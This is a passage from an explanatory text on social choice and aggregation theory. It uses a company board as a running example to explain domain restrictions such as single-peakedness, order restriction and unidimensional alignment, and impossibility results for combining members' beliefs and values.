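We can also line up the members without lining up the options. Preferences satisfy Paul Rothstein's *order restriction* if the members can be lined up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other. The dividing point can differ from one pair to another. When nobody is indifferent between options, this is the condition Elkind and colleagues call single-crossing. Their example is income tax, where we can line people up by income. If someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, we can expect people with lower incomes to prefer it too, because they gain more from redistribution.

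Order restriction gives the median member more power than single-peakedness does. For any two options, everyone on at least one side of her shares her preference, so she is always in the majority. If the number of members is odd, the group's whole ranking is the same as hers.

Order restriction neither implies single-peakedness nor follows from it. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ana ranks the investment levels low, middle, high; Ben ranks them high, low, middle; and Carla ranks them high, middle, low. The directors satisfy order restriction when arranged as Ana, Ben, Carla, and the company's ranking is the same as Ben's. But each option is some director's worst, so the preferences are not single-peaked. The board with four investment levels had single-peaked preferences, but no director held the majority's ranking, so those preferences could not have satisfied order restriction.

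Single-peakedness and order restriction each imply value restriction when preferences are strict. Both hold if members and options have positions on a line and each member prefers nearer options to farther ones. If every option is some member's favourite, order restriction also implies single-peakedness.

The table compares the restrictions for strict preferences. Its last column, based on figures from Elkind and colleagues, shows how many of the 720 possible rankings of six options each restriction allows in one group.

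| Restriction | Puts in a line | Requirement | Profiles allowed for three directors and three options, out of 216 | Most rankings of six options in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | Options | The option between two others is never the worst of the three | 168 | 32 |
| Single-caved | Options | The option between two others is never the best of the three | 168 | 32 |
| Order restriction | Members | On any two options, each side stands together | 204 | 16 |
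| Value restriction | Neither | Of any three options, one is never best, never middle or never worst | 204 | 45 |

For this board, value restriction and order restriction exclude only the profiles that produce a cycle. With more options, order restriction becomes the strictest of the four by this measure. Even under value restriction, the members of a group can hold at most 45 different rankings of six options.

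### When some members do not comply

The political scientist Richard Niemi argued in 1969 that only part of a group needs to have single-peaked preferences along a common line. As that part grows, cycles become less likely.

How much this helps depends on the size of the group. Suppose each director who complies is equally likely to hold any of the four rankings that are single-peaked from low to high, and any other director is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. With three directors, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 whether none or one of them has to comply, and it falls only to 1 in 24 if two do.

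A large group can avoid a cycle even if only a minority of its members have single-peaked preferences. Three of the four single-peaked rankings put middle above low, and three put it above high. These members therefore give middle a lead over both, on average, while the other members' votes tend to cancel out. As the group grows, this lead grows faster than chance variation in the votes, so middle becomes almost certain to beat both, leaving no cycle. This argument assumes that members' preferences are spread evenly, but in a real group they might be concentrated at the ends of the line.

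If only some members comply with the restriction, the group's ranking may be inconsistent. Suppose 50 members of a group of 101 rank the options low, middle, high, another 50 rank them middle, high, low, and one ranks them high, low, middle. Low beats middle by 51 votes to 50, middle beats high by 100 to 1, and high beats low by 51 to 50. The last member's ranking creates this cycle, but only because the others are evenly divided. If one of the first 50 members adopted the second 50's ranking, middle would beat both other options.

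### How widely majority rule works

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On The Robustness of Majority Rule*, show that majority rule satisfies five conditions on a larger class of preference domains than essentially any other voting rule. The conditions are the Pareto principle, independence, equal treatment of all members, equal treatment of all options, and a definite result apart from exceptional ties.

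This gives a group a reason to use majority voting even if it does not know which restriction its members satisfy. But the reason is weaker if the group cares less about independence. Some other rules rank the options whatever the members' preferences, and they do badly in this comparison because they violate independence.

### More than one dimension

A single line is often too simple to represent a company's decisions. Suppose the board is deciding how much extra to spend on factories and on research. Ana wants no extra spending, Ben wants 4 million for factories only, and Carla wants 4 million for research only. We can plot these ideals as points on a graph, with factory spending on the horizontal axis and research spending on the vertical axis. Each director prefers packages closer to their own point. They rank three possible packages as follows.

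| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No extra spending | 2 million for factories | 2 million for each |
| Ben | 2 million for factories | 2 million for each | No extra spending |
| Carla | 2 million for each | No extra spending | 2 million for factories |

Ben and Carla prefer spending 2 million each on factories and research to spending nothing extra. Ana and Ben prefer spending 2 million on factories alone to spending it on each. But Ana and Carla prefer spending nothing extra to spending on factories alone, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Every director has single-peaked preferences about either budget when the other is held fixed, but the cycle arises when the board decides on both together.

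For every package, there is another that a majority of the three directors prefers. The straight lines through each pair of the directors' ideals form a triangle, so no point lies on all three lines, and every package is off at least one of them. Moving the package straight towards that line brings it closer to the ideals of the two directors whose ideals lie on the line, and they are a majority.

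If the three ideals lay on one line, the middle one would win. Charles Plott found in 1967 that larger groups, too, normally have a majority winner only if it is one member's ideal package and the other members form pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. A small change in the direction one member wants can upset this balance. Gerald Kramer showed in 1973 that conditions like value restriction are also hard to satisfy in several dimensions, even when members' tastes differ only modestly.

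Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when members judge packages by distance and there is no majority winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, including one that everyone likes less than the starting point. For example, Ben and Carla are indifferent between a package and its mirror image across the line between their ideals. They would therefore both vote to replace the original package with one slightly closer to the line than the mirror image, even if it is much worse for Ana. A different pair can then outvote someone else in the same way. Whoever chooses the order of the votes could steer the company almost anywhere.

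One way of extending single-peakedness to several dimensions is too weak to prevent cycles. It requires that an option lying between two others on every dimension is never the worst of the three for any member. Elkind and colleagues prove that with two dimensions and at most four options, this rules out no combination of members' preferences, because we can always order the options along the dimensions in a way that fits them. With three dimensions, the same is true for up to 16 options.

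Part of the result still holds when the options are arranged in a branching tree. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that if preferences are single-peaked along every path through the tree, an odd-numbered group always has a majority winner. The group's ranking of the other options may still contain a cycle. Suppose all three directors rank the current business plan first, but their rankings of the three alternatives form a Condorcet cycle. The company then has a clear first choice but no consistent second choice if that plan becomes impossible.

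### Preferences over lotteries

Members could also accept limits on how they compare lotteries over the options, such as a coin toss between low and high investment, while remaining free to rank the options themselves in any way. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, let a group choose such lotteries and ask which preferences over them allow a rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence and treats all members equally.

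Preferences over lotteries must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the odds never reverses a strict preference. They must also be convex, which means, for example, that if two lotteries are better than a third, so is any mixture of the two. They must satisfy a technical symmetry condition as well, and the domain has to leave members free to hold a wide variety of preferences. But neither the members' preferences nor the group's have to be transitive.

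With four or more options, these requirements leave only one way for members to compare lotteries. If one option is drawn from each of two lotteries, a member must prefer the lottery that is more likely to produce whichever of the two she ranks higher, regardless of how strongly she prefers it. This restriction on members follows from Arrow-style conditions, whereas Black assumed his restriction.

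With five or more options, only one rule then treats members equally. To compare two lotteries, we imagine drawing an option from each and choosing a member at random. The group prefers the first lottery if that member is more likely to prefer the option drawn from the first than the option drawn from the second. When each lottery has only one possible outcome, this is majority voting.

Suppose the directors' rankings of the three investment levels form a circle. If the board has to choose among those three levels, its best choice is a lottery that gives each an equal chance, which ties with every other available lottery. Brandl and Brandt also apply the rule to 100 delegates choosing between four budgets, where a mixture means dividing the money in fixed proportions. The majority prefers budget A to B by a margin of 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The best result is one-sixth A,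 one-sixth B and two-thirds C. This application assumes that the delegates' preferences over budgets are convex in the required way, which excludes diminishing returns and cases where spending on one department makes spending on another more useful.

The group gives up transitivity in return. Its preferences over certain options can still form a cycle, and even one member's preferences over lotteries can do so. Suppose Ana ranks the investment levels none, low, middle, high, and compares three prospects:

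- *Middle*: the middle figure for certain.
- *None or high*: a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of high.
- *Low or high*: a 60% chance of low and a 40% chance of high.

She prefers middle to the none-or-high lottery, because that lottery has a 60% chance of giving her worst option. She prefers the none-or-high lottery to the low-or-high lottery, because it has a 40% chance of giving the better result and a 36% chance of giving the worse one. But she also prefers the low-or-high lottery to middle, because it has a 60% chance of giving something better.

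The impossibility returns if preferences over lotteries must be transitive. The restriction is much tighter for members who maximise expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Brandl and Brandt show that if the group must also maximise expected utility, each member can only sort the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With four or more options, the only rule that treats members equally is then approval voting, which ranks options by how many members find them acceptable.

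Brandl and Brandt argue that a group can choose rationally without transitive preferences. If it can mix any of its available options, it always has a best choice, and that choice remains best when other options disappear. They also reply to the objection that an agent with cyclical preferences would keep paying to swap one option for another. Such an agent could choose the best mixture at the start and would then have no reason to swap.

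This reply works only until the group draws from the lottery. If the result is low investment, Ben and Carla will want to change it to high. The company can act on its choice only if its directors agree to stick to the result, even though a majority of them would now prefer another option.

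## Restrictions on judgments that give a group consistent beliefs

As a group, Ana, Ben and Carla contradicted themselves when they voted on *p* (demand will rise), "if *p* then *q*", and *q* (the company will run short of capacity). Suppose Carla then learns that one of the company's older plants has to close. She still thinks demand will not rise, but she now expects a shortage anyway. Dan, who agrees with Ben, and Emma, who agrees with Carla, also join the board.

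| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Dan | Yes | No | No |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The five directors split three to two on every vote, but the company's judgments are now consistent and match Ana's.

### Lining up the members

Down each column of the table, the answer changes only once. List calls a profile like this *unidimensionally aligned*, which means that we can line up the members so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The accepting side can be the left for one proposition and the right for another, and the dividing point can move. List proved that if an aligned group has an odd number of members, the majority accepts exactly the propositions that the median member accepts.

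The proof resembles the one for order restriction, which is the same condition applied to propositions that compare options. Members who disagree with the median member about a proposition cannot be on both sides of her, because no single point on the line would then divide those who accept the proposition from those who reject it. So everyone on at least one side of her shares her judgment, and together with her they are a majority. The group's judgments therefore match hers, and they are consistent because hers are. This works for any set of propositions, however they are connected.

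List suggests that a group might come to be aligned because its members disagree along a single dimension, such as from liberal to conservative, and each proposition has a threshold somewhere on it. Our five directors run from optimistic to pessimistic about the company. Everyone up to Ana is optimistic enough to expect more demand, and everyone from Ana onwards is pessimistic enough to expect a shortage.

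We cannot line up the original board, in which Carla did not expect a shortage. Ben was the only director to reject "if *p* then *q*", so he would have to stand at one end, because in the middle he would have directors who accept it on both sides. Carla was the only one to reject *p* and Ana the only one to accept *q*, so each of them would also have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends.

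On this agenda, we can line up a board of any size unless all three of those sets of judgments appear among its directors. With three directors, this excludes only the six profiles that produce a contradiction, leaving 58 of the 64.

A group with an even number of members has two in the middle, and the majority accepts whatever they both accept. If Emma leaves the board, the middle two are Dan and Ana. The company still believes that demand will rise, but it has no view on the other two propositions because the votes are tied. If the board breaks each tie separately, it might accept that a rise would cause a shortage but deny that there will be a shortage, and its beliefs would contradict each other again. List proposes siding with the same member of the middle pair on every tied question.

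### Lining up the propositions

In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List show that we can also order the propositions. Here are the board's propositions and their negations, arranged from most optimistic about the company to most pessimistic.

| | not (if *p* then *q*) | not-*q* | *p* | *q* | if *p* then *q* | not-*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Dan | Accept | Accept | Accept | | | |
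| Ana | | | Accept | Accept | Accept | |
| Carla and Emma | | | | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Each director accepts an unbroken run of propositions, which makes the profile *single-plateaued*. The majority's judgments are always consistent in such a profile. Any two majorities share a member, so some director accepts both the leftmost and the rightmost propositions that the majority accepts. She must also accept everything between them, which includes all the group's judgments. Since her judgments are consistent, so are the group's.

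In a *single-canyoned* profile, each member rejects an unbroken run of propositions and accepts those at either end. Moving the right half of the order in front of the left half makes any such profile single-plateaued, because it joins the two ends.

When every member judges every proposition, both conditions are equivalent to unidimensional alignment. The conditions can differ if members can suspend judgment. For this case, Dietrich and List define a weaker way of lining up the members, *unidimensional orderedness*, in which those who accept a proposition must stand next to one another but can be in the middle of the line.

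In their example, people on the left find more government spending acceptable, people on the right want more spent on defence, and people in the middle tend to accept that if more government spending is acceptable, more should be spent on defence. Three of the five people accept each claim about spending, but only two accept the connection between them. The group therefore accepts the two claims and has no view on the connection. The median member accepts everything the group accepts, but also makes some judgments that the group doesn't.

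### Different line-ups for different topics

Suppose the three original directors also judge whether the company will need to borrow (*r*) and whether it will need to borrow if demand rises.

| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* | if *p* then *r* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

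Each director disagrees with both of the others on some proposition, so we cannot line them up for the whole agenda. But we can line them up on capacity with Ana in the middle, and on borrowing with Ben in the middle. The company's judgments on each topic are therefore consistent. The two sets of judgments are also consistent with each other, because the topics share only *p*, on which the company has a single view. The company agrees with Ana about capacity and with Ben about borrowing, so no director holds all of the company's beliefs.

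Dietrich and List give global warming as an example of an agenda with two topics. People might line up in one order on forecasts about emissions and hurricanes and in another on whether to introduce a carbon tax. Dietrich and List treat each minimally inconsistent set of propositions, together with their negations, as a separate topic. If the members' judgments on each topic satisfy any of the ordering conditions, the majority's judgments are consistent.

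When members judge every proposition on the agenda, we can ignore some of the longer inconsistent sets. Suppose a group accepts *a*, "if *a* then *b*" and "if *b* then *c*", but rejects *c*. If *b* is on the agenda, the group must also accept or reject it. Accepting *b* contradicts the last two of these judgments, and rejecting *b* contradicts the first two. So ruling out the shorter contradictions is enough to rule out the longer one.

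### Pairs of propositions that nobody accepts together

The most general of Dietrich and List's conditions is *value-restriction*, which involves no ordering. A profile of judgments is value-restricted if every minimally inconsistent set of propositions contains two that no member accepts together. Majorities cannot then accept every proposition in such a set, because the majorities for those two would have to share a member, who would accept both.

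On the original board, Ana accepted *p* and "if *p* then *q*", Ben accepted *p* and not-*q*, and Carla accepted "if *p* then *q*" and not-*q*. So for each pair of propositions in the inconsistent set, some member accepted both. After Carla changed her mind about the shortage, nobody accepted her old pair, so the contradiction could no longer arise.

For preferences, this condition is equivalent to Sen's value restriction. A Condorcet cycle is made up of three claims, and each of the three rankings that produce it includes a different pair of them. If nobody accepts one of the pairs, nobody holds the ranking that includes it.

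As with preferences, a group can be consistent without meeting any of these conditions if enough of its members agree. Dietrich and List also show that a group is consistent exactly when every minimally inconsistent set contains a proposition that the majority does not accept. Whether a group meets this condition depends on how many members hold each view. Value restriction and the ordering conditions depend only on which sets of judgments occur, so a group that meets one of them stays consistent even if members switch from one of those sets to another.

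### Restrictions that do not depend on what others think

In a *product domain*, each member has a list of permitted sets of judgments and may choose any of them, whatever the others choose. In a *non-product domain*, the sets a member may choose can depend on what the others choose.

Unidimensional alignment describes a non-product domain if the line can change from profile to profile. Ana's, Ben's and Carla's original judgments were each permissible, but not all three together. It would be hard to turn this into a voting procedure, since the answers available to Carla would depend on how Ana and Ben voted, which a ballot paper cannot reflect. The distinction between product and non-product domains also matters for studying strategic voting with game theory, which normally assumes that players can choose their strategies independently.

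The board could get a product domain by appointing only people who accept "if *p* then *q*". This would exclude Ben's view, but directors could hold any combination of the other three consistent sets of judgments without producing a contradiction. With three directors, this domain contains only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles, compared with the 58 that satisfy alignment.

Dietrich and List report that if every member has the same list of permitted views, the largest product domains on which majority judgments are complete and consistent are all value-restricted. This means that for each minimally inconsistent set of propositions, the group has to choose in advance two that no member may accept together. A company that wants guaranteed consistency without checking each combination of members' views therefore has to rule out some views that are reasonable for an individual to hold.

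### Why majority voting

On an aligned profile, the company could also get consistent judgments by copying the second director from the left. In the five-member example this is Dan, so the company would accept *p* and reject *q*, even though three directors accept each. List points out that a rule like this violates systematicity. The rule also depends on which end of the line we call the left, which is an arbitrary choice.

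Dietrich and List prove that, on a wide class of domains, majority voting is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- The group's judgments are always consistent.
- Everyone counts equally, as anonymity requires.
- If every member switches between accepting a proposition and not accepting it, so does the group.

The theorem assumes an odd number of members and an agenda without propositions that are true or false by logic alone. The domain must include the simple profiles in which members either judge one particular proposition or have no view on anything.

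We can prove this for five directors. The conditions imply that only the number of people who accept a proposition matters. Suppose two supporters were enough for the company to accept *p*. By the third condition, if two supporters are not enough for it to accept not-*p*, three must be. So two directors could accept *p* while two or three others accept not-*p*, and the company would have to accept both. Two supporters are therefore too few, so by the third condition three are enough. Similar arguments apply to the other numbers.

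The theorem shows only that if any rule meets the conditions on such a domain, majority voting does. It relies on profiles in which members suspend judgment on most of the agenda, so it does not cover groups whose members must answer every question. List has a similar result for those groups on suitable agendas, using anonymity and systematicity. Like systematicity, the third condition prevents a cautious board from setting a higher bar for accepting some propositions than others.

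### Estimates instead of yes or no

Many of a company's beliefs are about quantities, and these beliefs can be inconsistent too. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts forecasting a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. They all agree that GDP is productivity multiplied by the number of workers.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
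|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median productivity and employment figures imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. The average productivity and employment figures imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, about 74 billion more than the average forecast.

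The medians conflict because Expert 3 is in the middle on productivity and employment, but Expert 1 is in the middle on GDP. The averages conflict because the average of several products is not generally the product of the averages. The expert with the lowest figure for productivity has the highest for employment, which pulls the average forecast for GDP below the product of the other two averages. Averages would satisfy a constraint that involved only addition, such as total costs being wages plus materials, but medians can still violate it.

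Dietrich and List prove that the problem extends beyond these two methods. Their theorem applies whenever the constraints involve an irreducible connection between three or more variables. No rule can then accept every profile of consistent estimates, always give consistent estimates itself, and satisfy four further conditions:

- It treats members equally.
- If the group splits into two camps and they swap estimates, the result switches too.
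- The group's figure for each variable depends only on members' figures for that variable.
- The group's estimates stay the same if a member adopts them as her own.

Averaging fails the last condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but if someone who said 10 changes her answer to 15, the average rises above 15.

One way to keep the group's beliefs consistent is to allow only comonotonic profiles. A profile is *comonotonic* if, for any two members, one gives figures at least as high as the other's on every variable. We can then line up the members from lowest to highest, and the same person is in the middle on every variable. The median rule adopts all her figures, which are consistent. Rearranging the experts' figures for productivity and employment illustrates this.

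| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | 87 | 25 | 2,175 |
| Middle forecast | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| High forecast | 116 | 39 | 4,524 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |

The medians are now consistent with each other, but the averages still aren't, because the average GDP forecast is about 3,152 billion and the other averages imply 3,090 billion.

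Comonotonicity is plausible if the experts differ only in how optimistic they are about the economy in general, but less so if some of them expect automation to raise productivity while reducing employment. The median rule can still give consistent forecasts in some disagreements of that kind. Dietrich and List extend unidimensional alignment to quantities by requiring each variable either to rise or fall along a line of experts. Suppose three experts forecast productivity of 80, 100 and 120 thousand euros, and employment of 40, 30 and 20 million. Their GDP forecasts are 3,200, 3,000 and 2,400 billion, so the same expert is in the middle on all three variables. In the original example, no order of the experts makes all three variables rise or fall steadily.

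### As the agenda grows

Alignment excludes few profiles when three directors judge three propositions, but it is much more restrictive on a longer agenda. The answer to each question can change only once along the line of members. With ten logically unrelated propositions, the members of an aligned group can therefore hold at most 11 different sets of judgments, out of 1,024 consistent ones.

If three directors answered unrelated questions by tossing coins, the chance that they would be aligned is about 91% with three questions, 17% with ten and 1% with twenty. Adding propositions that combine these questions can only lower the chance. People who share an outlook are much more likely to be aligned than directors who toss coins.

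The easiest case is a group with only one source of disagreement. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Égré and Dietrich, 2026) uses the example of a vague word such as "bald". If people disagree only about where baldness begins, we can line them up by where they draw the boundary. A board might similarly agree on the company's finances but disagree about how much debt is too much. The paper calls this alignment "a very demanding condition" and says there is no reason to expect it when there are several vague terms or several sources of disagreement.

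Dividing the agenda into topics helps if the connections between propositions stay within each topic, but not if one proposition depends on propositions from every topic. Suppose a board of ten directors votes on nine assumptions behind a business plan, and also on whether all nine are true. Nine directors each reject a different assumption and accept the other eight, while the tenth accepts all nine. Each assumption passes by nine votes to one, but the board also denies, by nine votes to one, that they are all true.

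These ten judgments form a single minimally inconsistent set, so there is no smaller topic. List and colleagues use the size of the largest such set to measure an agenda's complexity. The larger the set, the fewer members need to reject each proposition in it for the group to contradict itself. The directors agree almost completely on every question, but their few disagreements are enough to violate every condition in this section, including value restriction.

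*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) proves that, as a group grows, its chance of contradicting itself can approach either zero or certainty, depending on how views are distributed. Suppose each member of a large group independently has an equal chance of holding Ana's, Ben's or Carla's original judgments. Then *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and not-*q* will each get about two-thirds of the votes, and the group will almost certainly contradict itself. If each member instead has a 60% chance of holding Ana's judgments, a majority will almost certainly accept *q*, so the contradiction will disappear.

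## When beliefs and goals must fit together

A company can have consistent goals and consistent forecasts and still reject a proposal that all its directors want. Whether it should build a plant, for example, depends on how likely demand is to rise and on what the company would gain or lose if demand does or doesn't rise, so its beliefs and goals have to fit together.

Economists usually model this by assuming that agents maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. If Ana thinks a project has an 80% chance of giving her a utility of 0.9 and a 20% chance of giving her −1.1, its expected utility for her is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.5. The zero point and unit of her scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so we have to decide how to compare one person's numbers with another's.

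### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under three conditions, a group's utility for each outcome is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. The first is that the options are lotteries with known odds, so nobody disagrees about the probabilities. The second is that the group and all its members maximise expected utility. The third is that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

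The proof begins with two lotteries that have the same expected utility as each other for every member. The group must be indifferent between them, so the members' expected utilities determine the group's. Suppose a coin toss decides between two other lotteries. Each member's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between her expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. With other odds, the two expected utilities are weighted by those odds instead. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the members' and averages in the same way, which is possible only if it is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant.

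This allows some weights to be zero or negative. We can rule out negative weights by requiring the group to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever all its members do. If the group must also strictly prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight can be positive.

Harsanyi considered a single profile of members' utilities, so his theorem does not conflict with Arrow's, and the weights could change whenever a member's utilities do. A partial fix is to require that if two committees with no members in common prefer the same option, they still prefer it after merging. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) prove in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* that under this requirement, if members' preferences are varied enough, each person's weight relative to the others stays the same whoever else is in the group.

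Harsanyi saw his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that this is controversial, because utilities that describe how people choose between lotteries may not measure how well their lives go. The objection matters less for a company, which needs a coherent goal whether or not that goal measures anyone's welfare.

### A project that everyone wants

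Suppose Ana and Ben run the company as equal partners and are considering a merger. Depending on the market, the merged company will concentrate either on making machines (state *s*) or on servicing them (state *t*). Ana wants and expects it to make machines, while Ben wants and expects it to service them. Keeping the company as it is would be worth 0 to each of them.

| | Probability of *s* | Value of merger in *s* | Value of merger in *t* | Expected value |
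|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Company, using averages | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both partners want the merger, but a company that averages their probabilities and their utilities will reject it. The average probability makes no difference, because the merger is worth −0.1 to the company in both states. If the company accepted the merger, it would be choosing something it values less than the status quo whatever happens. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe this as a conflict between two kinds of dominance, across people and across states.

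The company could accept the merger by favouring Ana, for example by adopting her probability of 0.8 and weighting her utilities at 70% and Ben's at 30%. The merger is then worth 0.3 to the company in *s* and −0.5 in *t*, so its expected value is 0.14. Now suppose the partners are offered a different deal, which has the same result as the merger in *t* but only a one-in-three chance of going through in *s*. Ana expects 0.02 from this deal and Ben expects about 0.65, so they both want it, but the company values it at −0.02 and rejects it.

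### Why no compromise works

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser 1979) proves that this problem is general. It assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and the group's values only on the members' values. It also requires the group to share any beliefs that all members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for everyone. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, the dictator.

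Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reached a similar conclusion without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. The group only has to respect its members' unanimous preferences and satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, under which an agent's preferences determine one set of probabilities and one set of utilities.

The merger shows why this is hard. Harsanyi's reasoning still applies when members disagree about probabilities, so the company's expected utility for any option must be a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. If the weights are equal, the company must count a gain for Ana in *s* four times as much as an equal gain for Ben, because she gives *s* a probability of 0.8 and he gives it 0.2. In *t* the probabilities are reversed, so it must count Ben's gain four times as much as Ana's. An expected-utility maximiser can't do this, because it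 has to value a given outcome the same way in both states.

Unequal weights do not help, because Ana's importance relative to Ben's is 16 times greater in *s* than in *t* whatever the weights are. The company can avoid this only by giving one of them no weight, and then it has to adopt the other's probabilities and utilities.

This impossibility is harder to avoid than the ones for preferences and judgments. When three directors ranked three options, removing the few profiles that produced a Condorcet cycle was enough. That would not help Ana and Ben, because any two people who differ in both beliefs and values will face the problem over some choice, unless their values are exact opposites.

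Because Mongin's theorem concerns a single profile, "dictator" means only that the group's attitudes match one member's in that profile. The dictator could be a different member when people change their minds, just as majority voting follows whoever is the median member at the time.

### How different the members have to be

With two members, the impossibility holds if their probabilities differ at all and neither person's utilities are just a rescaled or reversed version of the other's. Larger groups need stronger conditions. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proves a version of his theorem with two of them:

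- *Independent utilities*: for each member, there are two lotteries that only she cares to choose between, while everyone else is indifferent.
- *Independent probabilities*: no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', even with negative weights. This requires at least as many states as members.

If the members' utilities are independent, the group has to take its probabilities from one member. If the members' probabilities are independent, it has to take its utilities from one member. If both are independent, it has to take both from the same member. These results assume that the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever all its members do.

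Suppose the group must also prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator would be indifferent between some options when another member prefers one of them.

Without these conditions, a group can sometimes find a compromise. Suppose Carla joins as a third partner. She thinks *s* and *t* are equally likely, and her utility for any outcome is Ana's minus Ben's. The company can now give *s* a probability of 0.6 and set its utility for each outcome by doubling Ana's and subtracting Ben's. Its expected utility for any option is then two-thirds of Ana's plus one-third of Ben's plus four-thirds of Carla's. All three weights are positive, so the company respects every unanimous preference, although its beliefs and values match nobody's.

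The compromise is not very attractive, because it relies on Carla disliking whatever benefits Ben, and the company comes to dislike whatever benefits him too. Members' attitudes have to be related in some way like this when there are few states and outcomes relative to the number of members, but such a relation would be a coincidence when there are many.

### Values that depend on the state

Mongin also considers letting the value of an outcome depend on the state. This is sometimes reasonable for individuals, since money may be worth less to someone in a state where they are dead. If we allow it for groups, the company can add up Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, giving Ana's interests more weight in *s* and Ben's more weight in *t*. It then has consistent preferences and respects every unanimous choice.

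But the company no longer has definite beliefs. Its choices fit a probability of 0.5 for *s*, and they fit 0.9 equally well if we lower the value it puts on outcomes in *s* and raise the value it puts on outcomes in *t*. This is a serious loss if we want to explain the company's actions by its beliefs and goals. Some theories let values depend on the state and still give an agent definite probabilities. Mongin shows that in these theories the impossibility returns in a weaker form, which may affect only some of the states.

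We could also drop expected utility, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued groups need not maximise. But not every alternative would avoid the conflict. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a wide class of preferences that includes many other models of choice under uncertainty. He finds an impossibility throughout this class unless the group and all its members maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs.

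### Sharing beliefs or sharing values

A group can avoid Mongin's result if its members agree completely about either beliefs or values. If they have the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the group can give every member's utilities some weight. If they have the same values, the group can adopt those values and take a weighted average of the members' probabilities. The group's expected utility for each option is then the same weighted average of the members' expected utilities, so the group prefers any option that they all prefer.

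A board that agrees to maximise profit nearly has common values, provided its directors also agree on how much risk to take. A panel required to use an official forecast has common beliefs for the purpose of its decision, even if some members privately doubt the forecast.

These restrictions require members to agree on every probability or on the relative value of every outcome. They are stronger than single-peakedness or unidimensional alignment, which only require members' disagreements to have a common structure.

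Near-agreement still leaves some conflicts, but they may be limited to close decisions. If Ana gave *s* a probability of 0.51 and Ben gave it 0.49, the merger would be worth −0.08 to each of them, so both would reject it, as the company does. The company could still go against them on another choice, but only if at least one partner saw little to gain from it.

### Beliefs that overlap

People often can't give an exact probability. Suppose each member instead has a range of probabilities she finds plausible, and prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in that range. If different probabilities in her range favour different options, she reserves judgment.

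Such members don't have to agree completely. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) reports a theorem that Eric Danan and colleagues proved in 2016. The theorem assumes that members' utilities are independent and that the group ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every member does. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and every probability distribution that the group finds plausible must also be plausible to each member with a positive weight. The group can therefore give every member a positive weight as long as at least one probability distribution is plausible to all of them.

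Suppose Ana thinks the probability of *s* is between 0.5 and 0.9, and Ben thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.5. Both find 0.5 plausible, so the company can adopt it. At that probability the merger is worth −0.1 to each of them, so neither prefers it at every probability they find plausible, and the company can reject it without going against a unanimous preference. For any choice, if all members prefer an option at every probability they find plausible, they prefer it at the one they share, and so does a group that uses that probability and adds up their utilities.

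This restriction is easier to meet than exact agreement, because members can have different best guesses. But if Ana's range started at 0.51 and Ben's still ended at 0.5, the company would again have to ignore one of them.

### When everyone reserves judgment

Kurata and Nakamura argue that a member who reserves judgment also gives the group information. They consider the requirement that the group must not think one option is at least as good as another if no member thinks so. This requirement is almost the same as the Pareto principle when everyone has exact probabilities, but it is much harder to satisfy when members reserve judgment.

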